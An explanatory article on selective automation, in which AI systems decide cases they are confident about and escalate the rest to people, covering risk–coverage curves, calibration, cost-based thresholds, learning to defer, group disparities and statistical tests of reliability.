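# Selective automation: letting AI handle the cases it is confident about and passing the rest to people

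## What selective automation is and how it changes the reliability required

In selective automation, an AI system decides the cases it is confident about on its own and passes the rest to people. A case can be anything that arrives in large numbers and needs a decision, such as a cheque whose amount a bank must record, a chest X-ray or a customer's complaint. Banks were already using such systems in the 1990s. Language models have widened the range of work that might be automated this way, because they can attempt most kinds of office task but are not reliable enough to handle every case.

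### How a case moves through the system

For each case, the AI produces an answer and a confidence, a number meant to express how likely the answer is to be right. Some models compute this number from the probabilities they assign to the possible answers, while others state a percentage when they finish. Software then compares the confidence with a threshold the operator set in advance. If the confidence reaches the threshold, the system releases the answer without anyone checking it; otherwise, it escalates the case to a person, who decides it.

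*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to AI agents that audit patient records, for example to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record, applies the clinical standard and returns a verdict with a stated confidence. The threshold applies only after the verdict and cannot affect it, so an operator can run the agent once over a set of past cases and then work out what any number of thresholds would have done. If people instead step in halfway through a task, their intervention changes what the agent does next, so each policy needs its own run or simulation.

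Escalation differs from abstention, in which the AI itself gives no answer. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that picks one answer from a list that includes "I don't know" and learns in training when to choose that option. The operator, by contrast, sets the escalation threshold and can change it at any time without retraining the model. A system can use both, and it can also escalate for reasons unrelated to confidence, such as a rule that reserves certain cases for people or a customer's request to deal with a person.

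### The measures

Coverage is the share of all cases that the AI decides without a person, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Suppose an AI processes 150 of 200 invoices alone and gets 3 of them wrong. Its coverage is 75% (150 of 200) and its selective risk is 2% (3 of 150).

Raising the threshold normally lowers both numbers, and a plot of one against the other is the risk–coverage curve. The figures that Allahyar and colleagues give for their model trace one:

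| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Accuracy on the cases kept | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | 90.8% | 86.2% | 13.8% |
| 0.7 | 76.1% | 92.0% | 8.0% |
| 0.8 | 67.9% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 56.0% | 97.4% | 2.6% |

The model is the same in every row. At a threshold of 0.9, it keeps a little over half of the questions, and those account for fewer than a tenth of its errors. The same figures imply that on the other 44% of questions, the model would have been wrong about 39% of the time.

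Selective automation depends on two properties of a model's confidence, and a model can have either without the other. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that answers given at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Ranking quality, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. If three correct answers have confidences of 95%, 90% and 70%, and two wrong ones have 80% and 60%, the correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible correct-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

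Choosing which cases to automate depends on how well the AI's confidence ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, lets the operator predict how accurate the AI will be above a given threshold, such as 90%. An AI that is right on 80% of cases and states 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. An AI that states 60% confidence on each correct answer and 55% on each wrong one is poorly calibrated, but a threshold of 58% separates them perfectly.

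Medical studies more often report sensitivity and negative predictive value. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that a test flags. If 200 of 1,000 scans show disease and the AI flags 190 of those, its sensitivity is 95%. Negative predictive value is the share of cases called normal that are normal. If the same AI calls 500 scans normal and 10 of them show disease, the value is 98%. When an AI reports normal scans on its own and leaves the others to radiologists, negative predictive value is its accuracy on the cases it handles. A bad test can still have a high negative predictive value when disease is rare. If only 10 of 1,000 scans were abnormal, a program that called every scan normal would have a negative predictive value of 99% and a sensitivity of zero.

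### The argument about nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described progress there as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said each further nine takes the same amount of work, and roughly estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five or so years there.

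Under selective automation, an AI has to meet a task's reliability requirement only on the cases it keeps. Suppose a task requires 99.9% reliability and the AI is right 92% of the time. If it had to take every case, it would make 80 errors per thousand instead of the one allowed, and closing that gap could take years. But if its errors cluster where its confidence is low, it may already be reliable enough on a share of the work, and the operator can hand over that share now without improving the model. Karpathy expected call centres to go this way, with AIs taking 80% of the volume and passing 20% to people.

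In an invented example, an AI working alone would get 800 of 10,000 cases wrong, an accuracy of 92%. With a confidence threshold, it keeps 6,000 cases and gets 30 of them wrong, an accuracy of 99.5%. It would have got 770 of the other 4,000 wrong. Those cases go to people instead, who get 120 wrong, an error rate of 3%. Together, the AI and the people make 150 errors, an accuracy of 98.5%.

Of those 150 errors, people made 120. Most of what remains to be fixed is now human error, and a better AI would do little about it unless it also took over some of the escalated cases. A stricter threshold could even make matters worse. Suppose the operator raises it until the AI keeps only 3,000 cases with 3 errors, which gives the automated share its three nines. People now have 7,000 cases. If they still err on 3% of them, they make 210 mistakes, and the system as a whole drops to 97.9%. The AI had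 been making 27 errors on the 3,000 cases it gave up, where people make 90. (The returned cases might be easier for people too, in which case the loss would be smaller.)

So the argument about nines holds for the automated share of cases, but extending it to the whole task requires care. If the 99.9% requirement applies to every case, whether the AI or a person decides it, the system may make only 10 errors in 10,000 cases. Even if the AI made no errors on its 6,000 cases, people would need 99.75% accuracy on the other 4,000.

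### A cheque reader from the 1990s

Banks faced this problem early because typing in cheque amounts took a lot of labour. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) describes a neural-network system that finds and reads the amount written in figures on a cheque, and passes the cheque to a human operator if its confidence is too low. For the bank to consider a reader economically viable, it only had to read half of the cheques with an error of less than 1%, and people could do the rest.

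The system needed a confidence score that was comparable across cheques. The raw score for the best reading was unsuitable because a score that was good for one cheque could be poor for another. The designers therefore estimated the probability of the best reading given the image, which takes into account how well other readings of the same cheque fit.

On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, read 1% wrongly and rejected 17%. On the same cheques, the previous system had read 68% correctly, read 1% wrongly and rejected 31%. The better network cut the number of cheques passed to people by almost half, while errors stayed at 1% of all cheques. In the terms defined above, coverage rose from 69% to 83%. The new system's selective risk was about 1.2%, slightly more than the published 1% because it is measured only over the cheques the system didn't reject. The test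 was small, so the 1% error rate represents only six or seven cheques. Several American banks were nonetheless using the system from June 1996, and it was reading millions of cheques a day by the time the paper appeared.

Counting errors this way treats them all as equal, but a bank would consider some far more serious than others. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper on modern systems similar to the cheque reader, points out that a wrong letter in a paragraph of text matters far less than reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00. Lonkar proposes separate limits for errors in critical fields, such as amounts and account identifiers, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset those errors.

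### Two neighbouring arrangements

Many organisations instead have a person review every output. Coverage is then zero, because the AI decides nothing alone, and the organisation saves time only if checking an output is quicker than doing the work. Review does not always make decisions more reliable, because people do not always use the AI's answer well. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants judged whether statements were true or false, with or without seeing an AI's estimate of the probability. When the AI was confident, participants who saw its estimate were less accurate than the AI alone would have been, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. The best policy automated the confident cases and gave people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases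 added almost nothing.

The participants were laypeople, and the AI was GPT-4o, a leading model of mid-2024, so the result may not carry over to professionals. The advantage also depends on people still being able to improve some of the decisions. When Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best policy sent far fewer cases to people and was barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

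The other related method, a model cascade, also uses a confidence threshold, but a small, fast model keeps the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a larger model instead of a person. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) gives an example from a video game. At a threshold of 0.9, the small model kept 90.8% of 30,385 recorded game situations and agreed with its teacher, the model it had learned from, on 98.4% of them, compared with 96.1% across all situations. Both agreement rates were measured on recorded data, not in live play. The other 9.2% of situations could go to a larger model or to a person. That choice may matter little for the amount of computing needed, but it is fundamental to reliability, because machines still decide every case in a cascade and the two models together have to meet the full reliability requirement.

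### Three conditions

The argument about nines holds only if the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Accuracy doesn't measure this. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. In the clinical audits of Chatrath and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate when working alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But for the whole system to reach 76%, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and only 29.6% with Sonnet 5, which had the better ranking quality (0.681 against 0.601). Single comparisons like this are noisy, partly because some models state only a few different confidence values, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. The choice of confidence score can also greatly change how many cases the AI can handle. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper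 Prediction* (2026), when the kept cases had to be 95% right, a language model could keep almost none using its raw confidence, but 42% using a calibrated score that combined several signals.

Operators must also demonstrate the gain before anyone relies on it. As the automated share becomes more reliable, there are fewer errors to count, so an operator needs more cases to tell 99.9% reliability from 99%. In a test of 1,000 automated cases, 99.9% corresponds to a single error.

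Finally, people must handle the remaining cases well. Having a reviewer is little evidence that they do, so Lonkar proposes recording how often reviewers catch the machine's errors, accept its errors, change its correct answers and pass on ambiguous cases. Chatrath and colleagues did not measure their reviewers' accuracy and assumed that they would resolve 90% of escalated cases correctly. That assumption capped every system's accuracy at 90%, because none of the 16 agents in the study was right that often, even on the cases where it was most confident.

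## What theory says a confidence threshold can achieve

### Setting the threshold from costs

Where to set the threshold depends on how harmful a mistake is compared with the value of a person's time. C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule for machines that recognise printed characters, in a 1957 paper and again in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

Let c_l be the cost of an escalation (l for labour) and c_w the cost of a wrong decision, and suppose that a correct automated decision costs nothing. If the AI has probability p of being right on a case, releasing its answer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w. Escalating the case costs c_l. Escalation is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_w is greater than c_l, which rearranges to Chow's rule:

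**Escalate if p < 1 − c_l/c_w.**

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that only one threshold minimises the expected cost if the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated. When an error costs five times as much as an escalation, for example, that threshold is 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) adds that the rule does not need the exact probability. The AI handles a case whether its confidence is 88% or 96%, so the confidence only has to be on the correct side of 80%.

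When an error costs a thousand times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 99.9%, and small mistakes in calibration become expensive. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in the AI's confidence moves the effective threshold by the same amount. If an AI overstates its confidence by one percentage point, then at an 80% threshold, where an error costs as much as five escalations, it releases some answers that are only 79% likely to be right. Each of those has an expected cost of 1.05 escalations, so the operator loses almost nothing. At a 99.9% threshold, it releases some answers that are only 98.9% likely to be right, and each has an expected cost of 11 escalations. The operator would also struggle to notice the bias, because errors are so rare at this threshold.

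A bias can also differ from one class of answer to another. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports that this worked better on remote-sensing images.

Many operators cannot put a number on how bad an error is, such as a missed tumour. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) analyses two ways to set a threshold without that number. The operator can fix the highest acceptable selective risk and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise selective risk. On the published figures for the model of Allahyar and colleagues, a 5% limit on selective risk gives a threshold of 0.8 and a coverage of 67.9%. An operator who chooses 0.8 still accepts the same trade-off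 as someone who thinks an error is five times as bad as an escalation.

### The risk–coverage curve and the area under it

To draw a risk–coverage curve, an evaluator sorts past cases from most to least confident and calculates the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on. If the AI is wrong on the fifth, eighth and tenth of ten cases, keeping the top four gives 40% coverage and no errors. Keeping five gives a selective risk of 20%, keeping seven 14%, and keeping all ten 30%.

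The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so smaller is better. In this example it is 12.8%. If the AI had ranked all seven right answers above the three wrong ones, the area would have been 6.5%. A random order would give 30% on average, the same as the AI's overall error rate.

The area partly reflects how accurate the AI is overall, so it can make a model with poor confidence scores look good. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) instead compares each model with the best curve its accuracy allows. With a perfect ranking, an AI that is right on 80% of cases could keep up to 80% of them without an error. If it keeps more, it has to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy on the kept cases is at most 80% divided by the coverage. The area between the real curve and this ideal one measures how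 much accuracy is lost to imperfect ranking and other flaws. In the ten-case example, it is 6.3 points.

The model of Allahyar and colleagues answers 81.5% of all questions correctly. When it answers only the 90.8% it is most confident about, 13.8% of its answers are wrong, and the lowest possible error rate at that coverage is 10.2%. When it answers only the top 76.1%, 8.0% are wrong, and a perfect confidence ranking would have reduced that to zero.

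An operator with a particular target should look at the curve itself rather than the area under it. The area averages over levels of coverage that the operator would never use, and two models' curves can cross, so the model with the smaller area may still be the worse choice for a task that tolerates one error in a thousand.

### How many of the errors must be escalated

A simple count shows how good the ranking has to be. Let e be the AI's base error, meaning its error rate on all cases, c the coverage and r the target selective risk. Out of N cases, the AI would get e × N wrong. It keeps c × N cases, and at most r × c × N of those may be wrong. Dividing the second number of errors by the first gives the share of errors that may stay with the AI, and the rest must go to people:

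**Share of errors that must be escalated = 1 − c × r/e.**

The table applies this to an operator who wants to automate half of 10,000 cases with a selective risk of 0.1%. The AI keeps 5,000 cases and may get five of them wrong.

| Base error | Errors if the AI took every case | Share that must be escalated |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 99.75% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 95% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 75% |
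| 0.1% | 10 | 50% |

To meet the target while automating half of the cases, an AI with a base error of 10% needs a confidence score that misses at most one error in 200. With a base error of 1%, a much cruder score that misses one error in 20 is enough. In the last row, the AI already meets the target when it handles every case, and escalating a random half of the cases would catch half of the errors.

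The same formula gives the gain from a confidence score of known quality. If the system escalates a share s of its errors to people, the error rate on the automated cases falls by a factor of c/(1 − s). If it automates half of the cases and escalates 90% of the errors, the error rate falls by a factor of five, or about 0.7 of a nine. Escalating 99% of the errors makes it a factor of 50, or 1.7 nines. For the model of Allahyar and colleagues at a threshold of 0.9, the gain is about sevenfold, or just under one nine. To reach a selective risk of 0.1% at the same coverage, the model would have to escalate 99.7% of its errors instead of about 92%.

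Selection can therefore make up for some lack of accuracy, but it usually can't cut the error rate by several factors of ten. If an AI has a base error of 10%, and passing the less confident half of cases to people removes 90% of the errors, its error rate on the cases it keeps (the selective risk) is 2%. To reach 0.1% with the same score, the base error would have to be 0.5%. This assumes the score still catches 90% of the errors as the model improves, but it may catch fewer if the model is confident about most of its remaining mistakes.

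### Confident errors put a floor under selective risk

Some errors come with the highest confidence the AI ever gives. A threshold that excludes them also excludes every correct answer at that level, so they remain at every usable threshold. If these errors make up a fraction f of all cases, selective risk at coverage c cannot fall below f/c.

If 20 of 10,000 cases are errors of this kind, f is 0.2%. The floor is then 0.4% at 50% coverage and 1% at 20% coverage. Raising the threshold raises the floor because the same 20 errors make up a larger share of the remaining cases. A selective risk of 0.1% at 50% coverage is possible only if there are at most five such errors in the 10,000 cases, however well the AI ranks the others.

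Allahyar and colleagues report how often their model and five others were wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.95. Their own model made such errors on 0.72% of all questions. At most 56% of its answers had that much confidence, so its selective risk at a threshold of 0.95 was at least 1.3%. A higher threshold would reduce this risk only if the wrong answers in this top band had lower confidence than the right ones. The other models' rates of confident errors ranged from 0.25% to 2.65%. The model with the lowest rate had a larger average calibration error than Allahyar and colleagues' model (4.4% against 2.0%), so average calibration is a poor guide to the number of confident errors. That model's low rate may only mean that it rarely gave a confidence that high.

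Recalibration often does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Most methods replace each confidence value with a more accurate one but keep the cases in the same order. If answers given at 99% confidence are right 95% of the time, the method relabels them as 95%. This helps the operator choose a threshold by Chow's rule, but at any given coverage the AI keeps the same cases and makes the same errors.

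Rabanser and Papernot tested this with image classifiers of three sizes on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. Temperature scaling, a common method that divides a model's raw scores by a constant, consistently improved calibration but left the gap to the ideal curve largely unchanged. When there are more than two possible answers, it can slightly change the order of cases by confidence. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because the average can rank cases differently from any single network.

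A better score cannot remove every confident error. Rabanser and Papernot derive an upper limit on the gap that also accounts for inputs that don't determine the right answer, limits on what the model can learn, chance variation in the test sample, imperfect training, and changes in the data after training. The gap grew as they corrupted test images more heavily, and it was also large when a cancer-detection model received images from a different hospital. An operator who measures the floor on last year's cases may therefore underestimate it for this year's. Most of these experiments used images or artificial data, and how well language models rank their own answers has to be measured separately.

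### When a higher threshold lowers the error rate at all

In the ten-case example, keeping seven cases gave a selective risk of 14%, and keeping only the top five raised it to 20%. The risk rose because the stricter threshold removed two correct cases and kept the error at rank five.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the general condition. Raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if, and only if, every band of cases that an increase could remove is no more accurate on average than the cases above it. This is because accuracy above the old threshold is a weighted average of accuracy in the removed band and accuracy above the new threshold, so removing the band raises the average if the band was less accurate than the rest and lowers it if the band was more accurate. Doku calls a band that breaks this condition an inversion zone.

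Doku describes the condition as straightforward and focuses more on finding out when it fails. In one experiment, a model predicted film ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset, and its confidence depended on how many earlier ratings it had seen for the user and the film. When the model was tested on new users, dropping the 25% of predictions with the lowest confidence cut the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. When it learned from early ratings and was tested on later ones, dropping 10% cut the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035.

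Doku's explanation is that the number of ratings shows where data is missing, but not where tastes have changed since. A signal based on disagreement among five models did better on the later ratings. Dropping 25% of predictions cut the error from 1.024 to 1.001, though the error rose slightly at one point along the way. These differences are small, and dropping predictions at random moved the error between 1.024 and 1.028. The experiment is better evidence that a confidence signal can fail after the data changes than of how much damage this does.

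A system can meet the condition and still automate too few cases to be worthwhile. Doku also tested a system that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways. Accuracy rose with each increase in the threshold, from 34.8% on all cases to 98.6% at a threshold of 0.95. But at that threshold the system kept only 0.9% of the cases, about 90 of them, so the 98.6% figure depends on roughly one error.

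### The reliability of the AI and the people together

A low selective risk is only part of what an organisation needs, because people decide the other cases. Let a be the AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps, which is one minus the selective risk, and let h be people's accuracy on the escalated cases. The reliability of the whole system is then:

**R = c × a + (1 − c) × h.**

R is a weighted average of a and h, so it lies between them. If the AI is never more accurate than people, even on the cases it is surest about, R cannot exceed h, which explains the 90% cap in the study by Chatrath and colleagues.

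If the AI is more accurate than people on the cases it handles, the system's overall accuracy, R, can exceed human accuracy, h, but human errors still limit it. Even with a perfect AI, R is at most 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − h), where c is the share of cases the AI handles. If the AI handles half of the cases and people get 97% of the rest right, that limit is 98.5%. For the system to reach 99.9% with the same human accuracy, a perfect AI would have to handle at least 96.7% of the cases.

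The relevant h is people's accuracy on the escalated cases, which may be much lower than their accuracy on the full mix. The AI keeps the cases it is confident about, and people probably find many of those easy. A team that gets 98% of all its cases right might get only 94% of the escalated ones right. Both a and h can change with the threshold, so an operator who moves it has to measure them again. Experiments have measured people's accuracy on escalated cases, which matters as much to R as any property of the AI.

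Human error also changes Chow's rule, which treats an escalated case as solved. With human error included, an escalation costs c_l plus an expected (1 − h) × c_w, where h is now the chance that a person gets this case right. The AI should then escalate when p is below h − c_l/c_w. In the earlier task, where an error costs a thousand times as much as an escalation, the threshold falls from 99.9% to 98.9% if people are right 99% of the time on the cases near it. Sending them a case on which the AI is 99.5% likely to be right would add both labour and errors.

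### Learning to defer

The revised rule compares the AI with a person on each case, which is the central idea of learning to defer. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method, which includes the human expert's decisions in the loss that the system learns to minimise. Learning to defer sends a person the cases on which the person is likely to do better than the AI, whereas a confidence threshold sends the cases on which the AI is weak.

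Suppose an insurer has two claims and time for a person to review only one. The first depends on a blurred photograph. The AI has a 70% chance of being right, and a claims handler, who sees the same photograph, has a 60% chance. The second depends on a phone call with the customer, which the AI cannot access. The AI has a 90% chance of being right, and the handler, who can listen to the recording, has a 99% chance.

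With a threshold of 80%, the AI escalates the photograph and keeps the phone call, and the expected number of errors is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. A system that compares the AI with the handler on each case keeps the photograph and escalates the phone call, which lowers the expected number to 0.3 + 0.01 = 0.31 without making the AI or the handler more accurate.

To learn such a rule, a system needs examples of what people decided. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) use samples of an expert's decisions to train a classifier that answers cases and a rejector that chooses whether the AI or the expert decides. The natural objective is to minimise their combined errors, but this is hard to do directly, so Mozannar and Sontag use a smoother measure that extends cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers. They prove that this measure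 is consistent, meaning that minimising it leads to the best possible routing, given enough data and a flexible enough model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) lists later extensions to several experts and to tasks with numerical answers.

The gain depends on people and the AI having different weaknesses. If people struggle with the same cases as the AI and are always a little better, comparing the two may select much the same cases as a simple threshold would. A threshold needs only the AI's confidence and a record of correct answers, but learning to defer also needs human decisions on the same kind of cases. Those decisions can go out of date when staff change or when people start to see a different mix of work, as happens once the system begins to route cases.

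### Why abstention can widen gaps between groups

All of these formulas average over cases, and an average can improve while some groups gain little or lose. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. They chose datasets in which models were known to rely on shortcuts, features that usually go with the right answer but don't determine it. In the X-ray dataset, the task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

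Average accuracy rose on all five sets as coverage fell. The group with the lowest initial accuracy fared differently:

- In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, cutting average coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.
- In a test of recognising hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as coverage fell. Within that group, the model was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident.
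- On the other three sets, including the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy rose at some levels of coverage and fell at others.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong. A threshold removes cases with margins close to zero and keeps the confident answers, both right and wrong. In the groups that did badly, confident wrong answers were unusually common.

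An invented example with bell-shaped margins shows the effect. Three groups have the same spread and differ only in their average margin. The same threshold, one standard deviation, applies to each group.

| Average margin, in standard deviations | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% |

The threshold helps the strongest group most. The middle group also improves, but its gap with the strongest group grows from 24 points to 27. The weakest group gets worse because its right answers lie in the thinner tail of the curve, so the threshold removes a larger share of them than of its wrong answers. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions that includes bell curves, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and reduces it if accuracy starts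 below 50%.

The paper also compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same number of right and wrong decisions at each threshold but spread its abstentions across groups without favouring any. The real models did substantially worse on the weakest group. This suggests the gap between groups widened partly because the models' confidence was less useful for the people they already served badly, and not just because the models kept fewer cases.

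Jones and colleagues then trained models to reduce the error of the worst-performing group instead of the average error. These models started with more similar accuracy across groups, and raising the threshold consistently improved accuracy for the worst group. But this training requires a group label for each example, which organisations often don't have. The five datasets were also a hard test, because earlier work had already found shortcuts in them. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may rely on different shortcuts or fewer of them. An operator can check how a threshold affects each group by drawing a separate risk–coverage curve for each one. The overall curve is not enough, because it looked good in all five tests.

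## How to show statistically that the automated share is reliable enough

Suppose an operator tries 50 thresholds on past cases and finds one above which the AI made no mistakes. The perfect record may be luck. If the true error rate above that threshold is 1% and 100 past cases fall above it, there is a 37% chance that the AI made no mistakes on them. Luck is an even likelier explanation if the operator chose the threshold for its record, because with 50 thresholds to choose from, at least one is more likely to have a perfect record by chance.

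The simplest protection is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it once on a fresh set. The number of fresh cases needed depends on the reliability the operator wants to show.

### The rule of three

If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance that n independent cases contain no error is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest error rate compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

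(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

**Upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3/n.**

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. A series of 300 operations with no deaths is still compatible with a death rate of 1%.

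The same calculation works when the test turns up a few errors, but it then takes more cases. These are the approximate numbers of checked cases needed at 95% confidence:

| Reliability to show | With no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Only cases that the AI would have decided alone count towards these numbers. At 50% coverage, the operator has to run the AI on about 6,000 cases to get 3,000 above the threshold, though people need to check only those 3,000. The AI also has to be considerably better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half of what a 99.9% requirement allows, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 3,000 cases. The operator should fix the size of the test in advance, because adding cases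 until the results look good enough also makes it more likely that the AI passes by luck.

Some tasks may have too few cases to show this level of reliability. Suppose a law firm reviews 400 contracts a year and an AI could handle half of them on its own. After a year without an error, the firm can say only that the AI's error rate is probably below 1.5%. Showing that the AI is 99.9% reliable would take 15 years without an error. The AI may well be that reliable, but the firm cannot show it sooner from its own work. It can accept a weaker requirement, keep checking every contract, or use results from other firms and assume that their contracts are similar.

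*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups defined by age or gender. If one subgroup makes up a tenth of 3,000 error-free cases, the test shows 99.9% reliability overall but only 99% for that subgroup.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Testing a single threshold on fresh cases wastes information if it fails, because the operator then needs another fresh set to try a stricter one. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give an algorithm that searches for a threshold and tests it on the same cases. The operator supplies m cases with known answers, a target for selective risk and δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee is false. The algorithm then works as follows:

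1. Sort the cases by confidence and set the threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the errors among the cases at or above the threshold.
3. Find the error rate b at which the chance of seeing so few errors would be only δ/k, where k is the number of thresholds the algorithm will try. This b is the upper limit on the true error rate.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, which keeps more cases. Otherwise, try a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time and stop after k steps.

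The range halves each time, so k is only the base-2 logarithm of m, rounded up. If there are no errors among the n kept cases, step 3 reduces to (1 − b)^n = δ/k, which is the rule of three at a stricter confidence level.

Dividing δ by k accounts for the search, because each of the k limits then has at most a δ/k chance of being wrong, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most δ. With 10,000 cases, k is 14. For 95% confidence overall, each limit must hold with about 99.6% confidence, and the number of error-free cases needed to show 99.9% reliability rises from 3,000 to about 5,600.

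Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the network classified 93.5% of all pictures correctly. With a target error rate of 1%, it kept 78.6% of a fresh set and got 0.92% of those wrong. In all the tests they report, the error rate on fresh pictures stayed below the calculated limit.

The published limits on the error rate are meant to hold with 99.9% confidence (δ = 0.1%), but they look too tight for that. At the 1% target, the network made about 31 errors on roughly 3,900 kept calibration pictures, for which the formula gives an upper limit of about 1.5%, not the reported 0.99%. The results on fresh pictures are better evidence than the stated confidence.

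### Testing many rules at once

Many systems have more settings than a single threshold. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) run a separate hypothesis test for each candidate setting. Each test starts from the assumption that the setting is unsafe, meaning that its error rate exceeds the limit. The p-value is the chance that a setting with an error rate exactly at the limit would produce as few errors as were observed, or fewer. A small p-value is evidence that the setting is safe.

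Suppose the error limit is 5% and a threshold keeps 200 cases with 3 errors. The p-value is 0.9%, so the threshold passes at 95% confidence if it was the only candidate. If the operator tried ten candidates, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by ten, and the threshold fails because 0.9% is more than 0.5%.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing the 5% significance level among the candidate thresholds. The operator orders the thresholds before looking at the errors, usually from strictest to loosest, then tests each at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can be approved only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. However, the strictest threshold keeps the fewest cases, so it may fail for lack of evidence and end the search immediately. For an error limit of 0.1%, the operator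 should start with a threshold that keeps at least 3,000 cases.

With either method, the operator can then choose the approved setting with the highest coverage without further correction. The guarantee does not require the error rate to fall steadily as the threshold rises, so it holds even with the inversion zones that Doku describes.

### What conformal methods guarantee for language models

Conformal methods also set a threshold from cases with known answers, called calibration cases. They need no assumptions about the model, but new cases must be exchangeable with the calibration cases, which means roughly that the order in which the cases arrive carries no information.

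Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied one to questions answered by Google's Gemini Pro. The model answers each question several times, and an answer's score is the number of other answers that the same model rates as matching it. The system abstains if the best score is below a threshold. With n calibration questions and an error limit α, the method picks the lowest threshold that satisfies:

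**(wrong answers given + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.**

For an error limit of 0.1%, 999 calibration questions without a wrong answer are enough. That is about a third of what the rule of three requires, because the guarantee is weaker. The error rate stays within the limit on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of calibration questions, but an operator with an unlucky set may still exceed it. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also describe stricter guarantees that hold with high probability.

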